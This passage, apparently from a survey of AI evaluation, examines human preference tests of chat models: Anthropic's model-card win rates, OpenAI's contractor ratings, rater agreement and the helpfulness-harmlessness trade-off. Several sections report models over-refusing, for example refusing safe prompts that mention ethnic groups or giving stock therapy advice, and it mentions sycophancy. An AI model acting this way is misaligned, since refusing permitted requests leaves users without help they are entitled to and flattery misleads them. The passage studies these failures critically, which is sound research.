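In the ordinary helpfulness tests, workers preferred the model trained only for helpfulness, but that model did worse than the other one when compared with the writers. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, since the writers' requests differed from those that crowdworkers usually make. If they are right, a helpfulness ranking can depend on who writes the prompts.

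The researchers warned against reading much into the 57%. They considered many of the writers' prompts "softball questions", and few described a situation where the answer would have much practical value. They expected their models to fall well short of a capable human assistant working by chat, even one without internet access.

In one example from Bai and colleagues, a writer asked for a general explanation of fracking and then answered the request in two sentences, using a statistic the researchers consider arguably misleading. The model gave a longer and more balanced answer, which the researchers thought might simply be better. Another writer asked about the origin of the word "gaol". The model's answer was fluent but slightly wrong, and most readers would have needed a reference book to notice the error. Bai and colleagues concluded that people giving feedback no longer penalise a model's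 errors properly once they become this subtle. The model's errors were not always subtle, and one model insisted that five is greater than seven when the researchers deliberately tried to trip it up.

The models' small lead may also be partly due to their training on this crowd's choices, while the writers had only a few examples to guide them.

### Win rates in Anthropic's model cards

By 2024 Anthropic was publishing preference results in its model cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. The *Claude 3 Model Card* compares Claude 3 Sonnet with two older models, Claude 2 and Claude Instant. As before, raters saw two replies per turn and chose one. In 2022 Anthropic had largely left the meaning of "helpful" to its workers, but now it gave raters a specific type of task, such as writing, coding or answering questions about a long document, and instructions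 with criteria for that task.

Anthropic also ran some tests in eight languages other than English and had specialists judge replies in finance, law, medicine, philosophy and STEM subjects. The specialists preferred Claude 3 Sonnet to the older models 60–80% of the time. Anthropic put the improvement over Claude 2 at roughly 50 to 200 Elo points, depending on the subject.

Anthropic said that human feedback in these tests is noisy and that the situations crowdworkers invent are not fully representative of real use. It still considered the tests worthwhile because they detect differences that users care about and that standard benchmarks miss.

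Two later Anthropic documents, published four months apart, include results for the same two models, so they can be used to check whether the method gives consistent results. In June 2024, the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* gave that model's win rates against Claude 3 Opus. In October, the *Model Card Addendum* for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the original version as the baseline and again included Claude 3 Opus.

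| Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet over Claude 3 Opus, June | The same two models, October | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the original, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60% | 61% | 52% |
| Documents | 66% | 58% | 61% |
| Creative writing | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Following instructions | 56% | 54% | 51% |
| Following instructions about images | 61% | 66% | 57% |
| Languages other than English | 55% | 56% | 48% |
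| Honesty under adversarial questioning | 66% | 58% | 55% |

The October figures for the older pair are 100% minus Opus's win rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led in all seven rows in both months, and in five of them its June and October win rates are within five points of each other. In the other two, documents and honesty, its win rate fell from 66% to 58%, which would cut its lead from about 115 Elo points to about 56. Different prompts, different raters or chance could each explain a change of that size. Anthropic doesn't say whether these October figures came entirely from new conversations. If they include some of the June data, the agreement in the other five rows is less impressive.

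A shift of eight points is larger than several of the improvements in the last column. Anthropic described the upgraded model as better at coding (52%) and at following precise instructions (51%), but did not report how many raters or comparisons were behind either figure. It takes thousands of independent choices to reliably detect leads this small. The 61% for documents is much easier to believe. Harmlessness tests separated the models even less. All six models compared in October scored between 43% and 50%.

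The coding result also shows that preference tests depend heavily on what raters are asked to judge. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses automated tests to check whether a model has fixed real faults in open-source software, the upgraded model solved 49.0% of the problems and the original 33.4%. Raters chatting with the two models barely preferred the upgraded one. They may have missed an improvement, since a person comparing two pieces of code cannot easily tell which would work in a large project. The models may also have differed little on the kind of coding the raters saw. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the upgraded model scored 93.7% and the original 92.0%. A developer who relied on the preference test alone would have overlooked the upgrade's largest gain in coding.

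In the June tests, specialists gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet some of its biggest wins over Claude 3 Opus. It won 82% of comparisons in law, 73% in finance and in philosophy, 68% in medicine and 58% in STEM. These figures don't show whether experts see differences that other people miss, because the experts also asked different questions, and the models may have differed more in law than in creative writing. To find out, Anthropic would have had to show the same pairs of legal answers to lawyers and to ordinary crowdworkers.

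All of these tests compared Anthropic's models with one another, so they don't show how the models compared with those of other companies. Anthropic also chose the tasks, wrote the criteria and decided what to publish. The October figures did include a poor result, a slight loss for the upgraded model in languages other than English. Outsiders could not repeat the tests. The baseline changed with each document, so win rates from different documents are not directly comparable.

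### Real users' requests

Crowdworkers' invented requests differ from real ones, but OpenAI has found a way around this problem. It has hired hundreds of contractors to read what people type into ChatGPT, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* for the technology news site 404 Media in September. His account draws on leaked instruction guides, internal messages and real prompts.

A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads a user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation, and summarizes what the user seems to want. The contractor then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT replies. According to one guide, an excellent reply shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives accurate help and is clear, natural and "appropriately warm". OpenAI also uses the project to make ChatGPT less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree with users) and to stop it from describing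 itself as if it were human.

Anthropic's early workers asked the questions and judged the answers themselves, so they knew what they had meant, although they seldom needed the help. In Project Lily, the users do need help, but contractors who don't know them judge the answers. Contractors must commit to an interpretation in the written summary before scoring anything, and a reviewer could use that summary to spot a misreading. The interpretation could still be wrong, because the user is not there to correct it.

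Using contractors to judge replies may help with sycophancy in particular. People who ask a chatbot about their own plans may well choose the reply that praises those plans. A contractor reading the same exchange has no stake in the praise and has instructions to mark it down.

The contractors can also say in their critiques what was wrong with a reply. When a worker only chooses between two replies, the developer has to guess whether accuracy, length or tone decided the choice. Critiques take longer to write, however, and a developer can't turn them into a win rate without further work.

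OpenAI's project is meant to improve ChatGPT's replies. It is better evidence of how a large developer collects human judgments in 2026 than of how good its models are. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

Using real requests creates a privacy problem that invented ones mostly avoid. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI runs conversations through a filter meant to remove personal information, but the company acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. The dashboard sometimes includes a summary of what ChatGPT has remembered about the user, which can include where they live. The summary helps contractors work out what the user wanted, but it also makes the user easier to identify. Some of the prompts Cox describes came from people who had asked ChatGPT not to share the conversation.

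## The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness

A refusal such as "I can't answer that" can win a harmlessness test and lose a helpfulness test because workers judge only one quality in each test. A worker who is judging harm has no reason to mark a reply down for being useless.

Bai and colleagues measured this conflict by training a series of preference models, each on 42,000 comparisons. The mix ranged from all helpfulness comparisons to all red-team comparisons, in steps of 10%. They then checked how often each model picked the same reply as the workers on new comparisons of both kinds. Models trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse on the other kind than the 50% expected from guessing.

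A score far below 50% means that the preference model has learned to prefer the wrong reply. A model trained only on helpfulness favors replies that do what the user asked, which in a red-team conversation are often the harmful ones. If it is trained only on harmlessness, it favors replies that withhold help, which is usually a mistake when someone wants help with a recipe.

Mixing the two kinds of data largely solved this problem, especially in large models. When Bai and colleagues made each harmlessness comparison count ten times as much in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest preference model and by 1.5% in their largest. They suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, so they can apply a different standard to each. Adding a third kind of data, comparisons between summaries of articles, did not make large models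 worse at any of the tasks, so training on several goals at once does not always create a conflict.

The chat models showed the same conflict. Those trained only for helpfulness were far easier to red-team than those trained for both. But many early models trained for both gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy or professional help whenever they expressed any displeasure. Some of this caution remained in the finished model. When asked who the most beautiful person is, it apologized and said it was just an AI assistant with no opinion on beauty.

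### What the red-team data left out

Bai and colleagues attribute the stock replies to their decision to have red-teamers pick the more harmful of two replies at each turn. In training, they treated the other reply as the better one, but it only had to be less harmful than the one picked. After the first turn, both replies also continued a conversation that the red-teamer had been steadily making more harmful. The data therefore showed what to avoid but almost never included a good answer to a harmful request.

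A chat model trained on such data can earn a high harmlessness score just by recognizing suspicious requests and refusing them. This is easier to learn than being helpful, which takes some skill at everything users might ask about. One early model's harmlessness scores reached the top of the range found in the workers' data while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. More data of the same kind would probably not have helped, because a model that already refuses has little left to learn if refusing counts as the least harmful reply.

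The researchers wanted a model closer to a "hostage negotiator", one that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. As a partial fix, they used a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training. They also planned to collect new data in which red-teamers would choose the best reply instead of the worst.

In an early version of that experiment, workers had to write messages meant to provoke a harmful reply, then choose the least harmful one. Workers sometimes found this confusing, which led to errors in the data, and Bai and colleagues concluded that the task would need clearer instructions.

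An outside audit shows how rarely the data contained a good refusal. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the conversations in Anthropic's published data whose final reply counted as the more harmless one. They sorted them into three groups:

| What the "harmless" reply was like | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: the model declined for safety reasons or explained the harm | 11.8% |
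| Unhelpful: the model wrote nonsense, repeated the question or did not understand it | 44.5% |
| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

In nearly nine out of ten cases, the reply favored in the training data was either useless or harmful. The exact shares are uncertain because the researchers labeled the conversations themselves, with only one label for each. But so few replies were acceptable that a moderate error rate would not change the overall result. The workers had followed Anthropic's instructions but often had no good reply to choose.

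Chehbouni and colleagues conclude that much of the supposed trade-off comes from vague goals and poor data. They surveyed 100 influential papers that cite Anthropic's work and found that half mention the trade-off, often as an unavoidable consequence of making models safe. They accept that some of the conflict is real, since a fully helpful model would explain how to kill someone and a harmless one would not. But this conflict does not explain why a model refuses an innocent question because it mentions an ethnic group.

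### Telling raters to prefer engagement

The simplest remedy is to change the instructions. For *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) told raters in Anthropic's harmlessness tests to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, meaning the one that engaged with the request and explained what was wrong with it. This instruction applied only to the tests used to rank models. Anthropic had collected the human choices used for training earlier, when it asked raters only about harm. In a later policy memo, Anthropic also blamed evasive models on crowdworkers' tendency to reward evasive replies to unethical requests.

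Under the new instruction, the model trained only for helpfulness and the one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness were much closer in harmlessness than in the earlier tests. The researchers suspect that penalizing evasiveness lowered the score of the model trained for both and raised the score of the helpfulness-only model. They could not isolate this effect because they had also switched from Mechanical Turk and Upwork to workers from Surge AI.

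The instruction also made the harmlessness Elo score depend partly on how well a model refused, so the score no longer measured only harm and could not be compared with scores from before the change. Late in training, the score of the model trained for both qualities began to fall, probably because the model was becoming more evasive. But Anthropic also used an AI model to predict how red-teamers would rate an attack's success on the 0-to-4 scale, and its predictions on 64 selected prompts indicated that the same chat model became less harmful during training.

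*Constitutional AI* used these tests to evaluate a new training method. An AI model guided by 16 written principles first rewrote harmful replies, then supplied the harmlessness labels in place of workers. The resulting models were almost never evasive. In tests of 24 model versions, with 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons, workers found the new models less harmful than the earlier ones at a given level of helpfulness. The test instructions somewhat favored the new models by rewarding the behavior that Anthropic had designed the method to produce.

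The method reduced the conflict but did not remove it. As the AI model repeatedly revised a reply, a preference model trained on human harmlessness choices scored it higher each time, while one trained on helpfulness scored it lower. With too much training, the chat models became overly harsh or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". This resembles the early models' advice to seek therapy. A rater who sees such a phrase once may well like it, since the problem is obvious only to someone who reads it in many replies.

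### Separate labels for the same reply

Another remedy is to have people judge replies to harmful requests they didn't write, so that they don't have to provoke a model and reward its resistance at the same time. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took opening questions from Anthropic's red-team sessions and one other collection, and used a small language model to write several answers to each. More than 70 crowdworkers, all with at least a college-level education, then judged the answers.

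Workers first checked each question-and-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violations, self-harm and financial crime, and labeled the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer had to come above every unsafe one.

Ji and colleagues define helpfulness without regard to harm, so an accurate, step-by-step answer about making methamphetamine counts as both helpful and extremely harmful. Their separate labels let a developer tell whether the worse of two replies was useless, dangerous or both, whereas Anthropic's original red-team data shows only that one reply was worse than the other.

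The larger version of the dataset contains about 334,000 safety labels covering nearly 100,000 different question-answer pairs, and about 362,000 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness. Workers agreed on 62% of the helpfulness comparisons and 61% of the harmlessness comparisons, so both judgments were difficult even when made separately.

*BeaverTails* encourages answers that guide the user in a better direction, but its safety label does not show whether a model did this or simply refused. *CourtGuard* (2026), a study of adapting safety checks to different written policies, notes that a harmful question can be labeled safe with either kind of answer. Many other datasets count the harmful intent of the question, so they could label the same exchange unsafe. Differences in safety rates across datasets may therefore reflect different definitions of safety. Because the questions come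 from red-teaming, the helpfulness rankings mostly show how well answers serve provocative requests and give little evidence about whether a model refuses ordinary ones.

The same research group also produced PKU-SafeRLHF, which *Granite Guardian* (2024), a paper on models that detect harmful text, describes as using *BeaverTails* questions with a focus on human comparisons between safe and unsafe replies. The group's related training method, Safe RLHF, uses two models in place of a single preference model. One predicts a reply's helpfulness, R, and the other predicts its harm, or cost, C. The chat model then learns to

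maximize the average of R, while keeping the average of C at or below a limit d.

A standard way to do this is to train on R − λC, where λ is the weight on harm. The weight rises while the average cost is above the limit, d, and falls when it is below. The developer chooses d rather than λ, and a stricter limit generally makes the model less helpful.

### Rewarding safe partial help

OpenAI tried to reduce the conflict by rewarding models for giving as much help as they safely could. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe a weakness in refusal training, which teaches a model to answer or refuse depending on what the user seems to intend. They worded a request for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge in two slightly different ways. The o3 model answered one version in full and flatly refused the other, which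 sounded a little more suspicious.

Their method, safe completion, judges the reply instead of the user. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each reply earns the reward

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A serious violation of OpenAI's content policy has a safety score of zero, while a minor or borderline one gets something in between. Helpfulness can be direct, by doing what the user asked, or indirect, by explaining a refusal well or suggesting something safer.

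OpenAI multiplies a reply's helpfulness score (h) by its safety score (s), so a reply needs both to earn a high reward. Suppose a dangerous answer has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a refusal with useful alternatives has h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6. If OpenAI averaged the scores instead, the dangerous answer would earn 0.5 and the bare refusal 0.55, so training would substantially reward both kinds of bad reply.

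Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. The models in the first pair differed only in their safety training. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differed in their design, training data and general ability. They used about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive topics, and an AI model graded four replies to each.

In the first pair, safe completion made replies safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and kept safety about the same on other prompts. On prompts with clear harmful intent, it raised the average helpfulness of safe replies by more than one point on a four-point scale. The scale explains much of this gain. A flat refusal scores 1, general safety advice 2 and suitable alternatives up to 3, so a model that has learned to add advice and alternatives will score higher almost automatically. Finding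 out whether users value those additions would require asking people.

OpenAI ran a preference test with outside reviewers on 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, some of them harmless. Three to five reviewers, chosen for a strong record on professional tasks, judged each pair of replies without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated the safety of each reply from 0 to 3 and chose the more helpful reply, with ties allowed.

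| Models compared | Replies rated safe or borderline safe | Chosen as more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Same model, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completion) | 90% | 56% |

Excluding ties, the safe-completion model in each pair won about 64% of the helpfulness choices, a lead of roughly 100 Elo points. Reviewers also rated a third fewer of its replies clearly unsafe in the first pair, and half as many in the second. The first pair is better evidence for the training method because its two models were meant to differ only in how they were trained.

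These results show that refusal training had made models less helpful than necessary, but not that the conflict is gone, because OpenAI did not include a model trained only to be helpful. Raters would presumably often choose such a model as more helpful on dangerous requests because it would answer them in full.

The test design improves on Anthropic's early red-team sessions in two ways. Reviewers rate each reply's safety separately, so they can mark both as unsafe. They also choose the more helpful reply from the same pair, so a bare refusal can receive a good safety rating and then lose on helpfulness.

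Other developers and researchers have moved in the same direction. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic's training of Claude 3.7 Sonnet favored replies that both followed its policy and were more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on explanations and safer alternatives. Its own approach is more cautious than OpenAI's because it keeps the refusal and tries to make the rest of the reply more constructive, while OpenAI's safe completions may answer part of a risky request.

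### Testing for over-refusal

Over-refusal is easy to miss in ordinary preference tests because red-teamers send requests that a model often should refuse, and people seeking everyday help seldom ask anything that sounds dangerous. XSTest, a widely used set of test prompts, checks for over-refusal with safe requests that contain alarming words or topics. For example, a model might refuse a harmless question about killing a computer process. XSTest also includes unsafe requests.

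Chehbouni and colleagues used XSTest to see what models learn from Anthropic's data. They chose three small, older models that had not had extensive safety training, and trained one copy of each on the helpfulness comparisons alone and another on the full dataset. They then counted refusals:

| Model | Safe prompts refused, helpfulness data only | Safe prompts refused, full data | Unsafe prompts refused, helpfulness data only | Unsafe prompts refused, full data |
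|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 0.1% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 1.4% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 1.0% | 62.5% |

The harmlessness data made all three models refuse far more unsafe requests, but they also refused between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. A test of harmlessness alone would have shown the improvement and missed the refusals of safe requests.

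Refusal rates also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. The researchers swapped the names of 50 groups into XSTest's prompts about discrimination. The GPT-2 model trained on the full data refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. Some terms, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", appear more often in the red-team conversations than in the helpful ones, so a model could learn to treat the words themselves as signs of a harmful prompt.

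To test this explanation, the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of the 50 terms and retrained the models. GPT-2's refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 34% to 23%, but its refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 61% to 49%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general drop in refusals. Pythia's refusals of safe prompts rose slightly.

These rates are not a guide to current products, because they come from small models and the researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". That search would also count apologies for not understanding a question, which are common in the training data. The comparison between copies of the same model is more informative, because the researchers used the same search on both.

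An over-refusal test of this kind is much cheaper than a preference test because it needs no raters once someone has written the prompts. It also exposes a model that refuses everything, because the model's refusal rate would be 100% on both the safe and the unsafe prompts. But it can't show whether a refusal was tactful or whether a partial answer would have been useful, and people still have to decide which prompts are safe.

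### The weighting problem

Better tests can tell a developer how helpful and how harmless its models are, but the developer still has to decide how much each quality matters. Suppose it tests two new models, X and Y, against the same older model:

| Model | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 40% |
| Y | 45% | 65% |

If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, the models' overall scores are

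X: 70w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 30w
Y: 45w + 65(1 − w) = 65 − 20w.

Model X is ahead when w, the weight on helpfulness, is greater than 0.5. With equal weights, the two models tie at 55%. Asking more workers would make the four win rates more precise, but the workers' choices don't determine what w should be.

Even when both qualities get half the weight, the result still depends on the older model used for comparison. If that model had been 400 Elo points more helpful and just as harmless, X's helpfulness win rate would be about 19% and Y's about 8%. The gap between them would shrink from 25 percentage points to 11, and helpfulness would need about 69% of the weight for X to lead, although neither X nor Y had changed. Using Elo scores avoids this problem, but the developer still has to decide how many points of helpfulness are worth one point of harmlessness.

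The result also depends on how the developer combines the two win rates. Equal weights gave a tie. If the developer instead multiplied the win rates, as OpenAI multiplies scores for individual replies, X would get 0.28 and Y about 0.29, so Y would win narrowly.

A developer can also ask raters to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. OpenAI's reviewers chose which reply struck the right balance between being helpful and avoiding harm, and they favored the safe-completion models. This gives a single ranking, but it depends on how the people OpenAI hired weigh the two, and on a set of prompts about illicit behavior. A different mix of prompts could produce a different winner. Reviewers also see one exchange at a time, while a developer has to think about everyone who might send the same request. A detailed answer about a virus could be right for nearly all of them and still be a bad policy.

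### Who should choose the balance

In Anthropic's early approach, researchers largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, but the researchers themselves decided how to balance the two. Bai and colleagues report that by adjusting the emphasis in training, they could produce models that avoided sensitive topics almost entirely or models that nearly always engaged with them.

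*Constitutional AI* argues that a developer can't avoid choosing principles for its models, and that leaving them unstated only hides the choice. A short written list is easier to inspect and criticize than tens of thousands of private labels. The researchers chose their own 16 principles ad hoc, for research, and thought a larger set of stakeholders should in future refine such principles and adapt them to where and how people will use the model. They did not say who the stakeholders should be or how to settle disagreements among them.

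OpenAI makes the main decision about how to balance helpfulness and harmlessness in its own policy. Its old rule on illicit behavior was to refuse requests that sought, or came close to seeking, instructions for wrongdoing. The new rule depends on whether a reply would make harm materially easier, so the model can now describe common methods of car theft in general terms, but must still refuse someone who states a clear intent to do harm. This moved the balance towards helpfulness before any reviewer saw a reply. The reviewers then provided an outside check by using their own judgment instead of the policy. Their judgments could show that most people find the policy too strict or too loose, although OpenAI would still decide whether to change it.

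Chehbouni and colleagues object to using one broad category of harm. Leaked personal data, racist language and instructions for a crime are different problems, and they want developers to address each one with the relevant expertise and an understanding of its social context. They also argue that a good system has to work for everyone, so developers should treat safety as part of its quality from the start. Their approach would replace one overall weight with many smaller decisions. People would still have to make each decision, but a privacy specialist could set the rule for personal data without also deciding what a model may explain about drugs.

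## How far raters agree

The results of a preference test depend on whether other raters would have made the same choices. Researchers check this by showing the same pairs of replies to two people. The agreement rate is the share of pairs for which both people pick the same reply.

Two people choosing at random between two replies would still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

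κ = (agreement rate − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time. With chance agreement at 50%, their kappa is (0.63 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.26.

Raters agree by chance more often when one answer is much more common than the other. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of disability-related harm in language models, pairs of raters labeled replies harmful or safe. They agreed on 382 of 525 replies (73%), but their average kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.31, because two people who both call most replies safe will often agree by luck.

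Even with a kappa of 0.26, each rater may be right about three times out of four. Suppose one reply in every pair really is better, and each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 63% then corresponds to a p of about 0.75.

Mistakes at that rate pull a win rate towards 50%. If model A gives the better reply 60% of the time, these raters choose it only 55% of the time. The developer then needs about 780 comparisons instead of 200 to detect A's lead, by the earlier sample-size formula.

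### Anthropic's check on its crowdworkers

The 63% comes from about 320 comparisons that Bai and colleagues took from their held-out test data. They compared the crowdworkers' choices, their own and a preference model's. The preference model agreed most with the crowdworkers, as expected, because Anthropic had trained it to predict their choices. The largest preference model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

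A likely explanation is that the model had learned from many workers' choices, so one person's mistakes had little effect on it. Mistakes that most of the workers made would still affect it.

With only about 320 comparisons, the margin of error is about five points. The researchers also suspected that the sample was poor, because the preference model's accuracy was several points lower on it than on the full test set. Agreement was lower than in similar projects, including OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, but close to the 61% and 62% among the *BeaverTails* workers.

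### Experts and crowdworkers on the same replies

Anthropic's check compared crowdworkers with the people who had hired them. MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between six models, allows a broader test. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the dataset had 227 raters, and the experts each had a graduate degree in the relevant field.

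Raters in MultiPref have low agreement overall. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, a similar dataset. These kappas are weighted, so two raters who clearly prefer opposite replies count as disagreeing more than two who slightly prefer opposite replies. The similarity between MultiPref's 0.268 and Anthropic's 0.26 therefore means little.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, examined whether the experts and the crowdworkers would have produced different results, but each group had only two people per comparison. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, counting ties as a separate answer, so about half the comparisons have no expert majority. Depending on the rule Jha used for split votes, the share of comparisons in which the groups favored opposite replies ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%.

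Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The two groups gave different answers in 23.6% of these. They chose opposite winners in 9.2%, and in the other disagreements one group called a tie.

These figures don't prove that experts and crowdworkers have different standards, because a second pair of crowdworkers might also have disagreed with the first. If all four raters had the same 80% chance of picking the better reply, the two pairs would choose opposite winners in about 11% of the comparisons where the raters within each pair agreed. Jha does not report whether a crowdworker agrees less often with an expert than with another crowdworker, which would be a useful control.

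The models' win rates are better evidence of a difference between experts and crowdworkers. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about one point with this many comparisons, so the two groups probably have somewhat different tastes.

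### Why six models are too few

Both groups' labels put the six models in the same order. Jha warns that this may be only because the models were too far apart to swap places. Two neighboring models swap only if changing the raters shifts one relative to the other by more than the gap between them. Jha estimates that these relative shifts have a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so any two models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping.

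A longer leaderboard has smaller gaps. Jha spread different numbers of models evenly over the same range of win rates and calculated the chance that at least one would move:

| Models | Gap between neighbors | Chance that at least one model moves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

The match Jha cites in support of the table looks like a coincidence. Repeatedly resampling the real data moved at least one of the six models 28% of the time, the same figure as in the table. But the table assumes evenly spaced models, and the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha puts the closest pair's chance of swapping at 38%, and applying the table's method to the real gaps gives about 60% for the whole leaderboard.

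The exact percentages therefore aren't very reliable, but the reasoning behind them is sound. A two-point shift can't close an 11-point gap, but it could erase the lead of a new model that wins 52% of comparisons with the old version. A developer that changes its raters between two tests may mistake a difference in the raters' tastes for an improvement in the model.

How an analyst handles split votes can also affect the ranking. Four of Jha's five approaches left the order unchanged, but the fifth changed the positions of four of the six models. Jha attributes this change to an imbalance in the data, where the second reply wins 1.78 times as often as the first.

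Jha repeated the analysis on MT-Bench, using 246 sets of judgments in which the benchmark's creators agreed among themselves and the experts they had recruited also agreed among themselves. The two groups gave different answers in 30.5% of the sets and chose opposite winners in 8.5%, and the order of six models again stayed the same. This suggests the pattern is not limited to MultiPref, though the MT-Bench comparison involves no crowdworkers.

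### Agreement depends on what raters compare

Raters find it harder to choose between two good replies than between a good one and a bad one. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts through Upwork to rank research reports written by six AI systems. Two experts judged each set of reports, and they agreed 73.1% of the time on the two systems that differed most in quality, but only 55.3% on the best two and 55.0% across all six.

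If the researchers sampled the systems evenly, each pair had only about 40 comparisons, so chance could account for part of this 18-point difference. The difference was smaller but in the same direction when three systems were compared, with 64.1% agreement on three distinct systems and 57.0% on the best three.

Jha did not find this pattern in MultiPref. Experts and crowdworkers gave different answers about half the time, whether the models were close in quality or far apart. However, in about half the comparisons this measure depends on a rule for handling split votes, and that rule could hide a real effect.

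How ties are counted can change an agreement rate even more. Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. They report that giving these cases half credit raises agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. This can't be right, because half credit on the remaining 45% could add at most 22.5 points, but full credit would explain the higher figure.

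Agreement rates from different studies can't be used to rank raters. Hwang and colleagues list other evaluations of AI-written reports with agreement between 68% and 84%, but these compared different systems and asked different questions. Raters in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) gave the same harm score to 79% of one model's replies, and most disagreements across all the models were by a single step. They scored one reply at a time, so the 79% figure isn't evidence that they were more careful than Anthropic's workers.

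### Who sees harm

To study how raters' backgrounds affect judgments of harm, researchers need many people to judge the same conversations. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in each combination of age group and ethnicity. All of them judged the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a "yes" to any kind of harm made a rater's judgment "unsafe". After removing 19 raters for poor work, the researchers had 104 judgments of each conversation. About 60% of the judgments were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

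Google's in-house safety experts were much stricter than the crowd. Their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of conversations. In 30% only the experts called the reply unsafe, and in 4% only the crowd did. A developer using the crowd's majority would have passed about 105 replies that the experts would have failed. These experts also write the guidelines for raters, so their labels may reflect company policy more closely, but that doesn't make them right about what users find harmful.

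Ethnic groups differed in how much their own members agreed, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest agreement on one measure and White raters on two others. High agreement within a group does not mean the group is strict, since its members could all agree that a reply is safe.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that divided groups of raters. In one, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot answered kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered the response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education labeled the response unsafe, while those with a high school education or less labeled it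 safe.

Such examples show what people may disagree about, but they are weak evidence about whole generations. After Aroyo and colleagues removed raters whose work was poor, 27 people remained in the oldest group. For a group that small, the share giving a particular answer about one conversation has a margin of error of up to 19 percentage points, so two groups can easily have opposite majorities by chance. Oesterling and colleagues say that their results cannot predict what an individual will think and do not show that background causes the differences.

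*Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, also found differences between groups of raters. Women gave higher scores than men for both harm to themselves and harm to others. Raters scored harm to others higher than harm to themselves, and this gap was larger among men than women and among White raters than non-White raters. Both differences in the gap were statistically significant but small, at about 0.16 for gender and 0.07 for ethnicity on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

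Raters' personal experience may affect their scores more than broad categories do. For *DisaBench*, four raters scored how harmful prompts were, and each gave the highest scores to the kinds of harm closest to their own disability. Their typical scores ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the kinds of harm in almost the same order. If this holds more widely, a strict rater and a lenient one could often agree on which of two replies is worse while disagreeing on whether either is acceptable. A side-by-side ranking would then depend less on who the raters are than a count of unsafe replies would.

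### Error, unclear instructions and values

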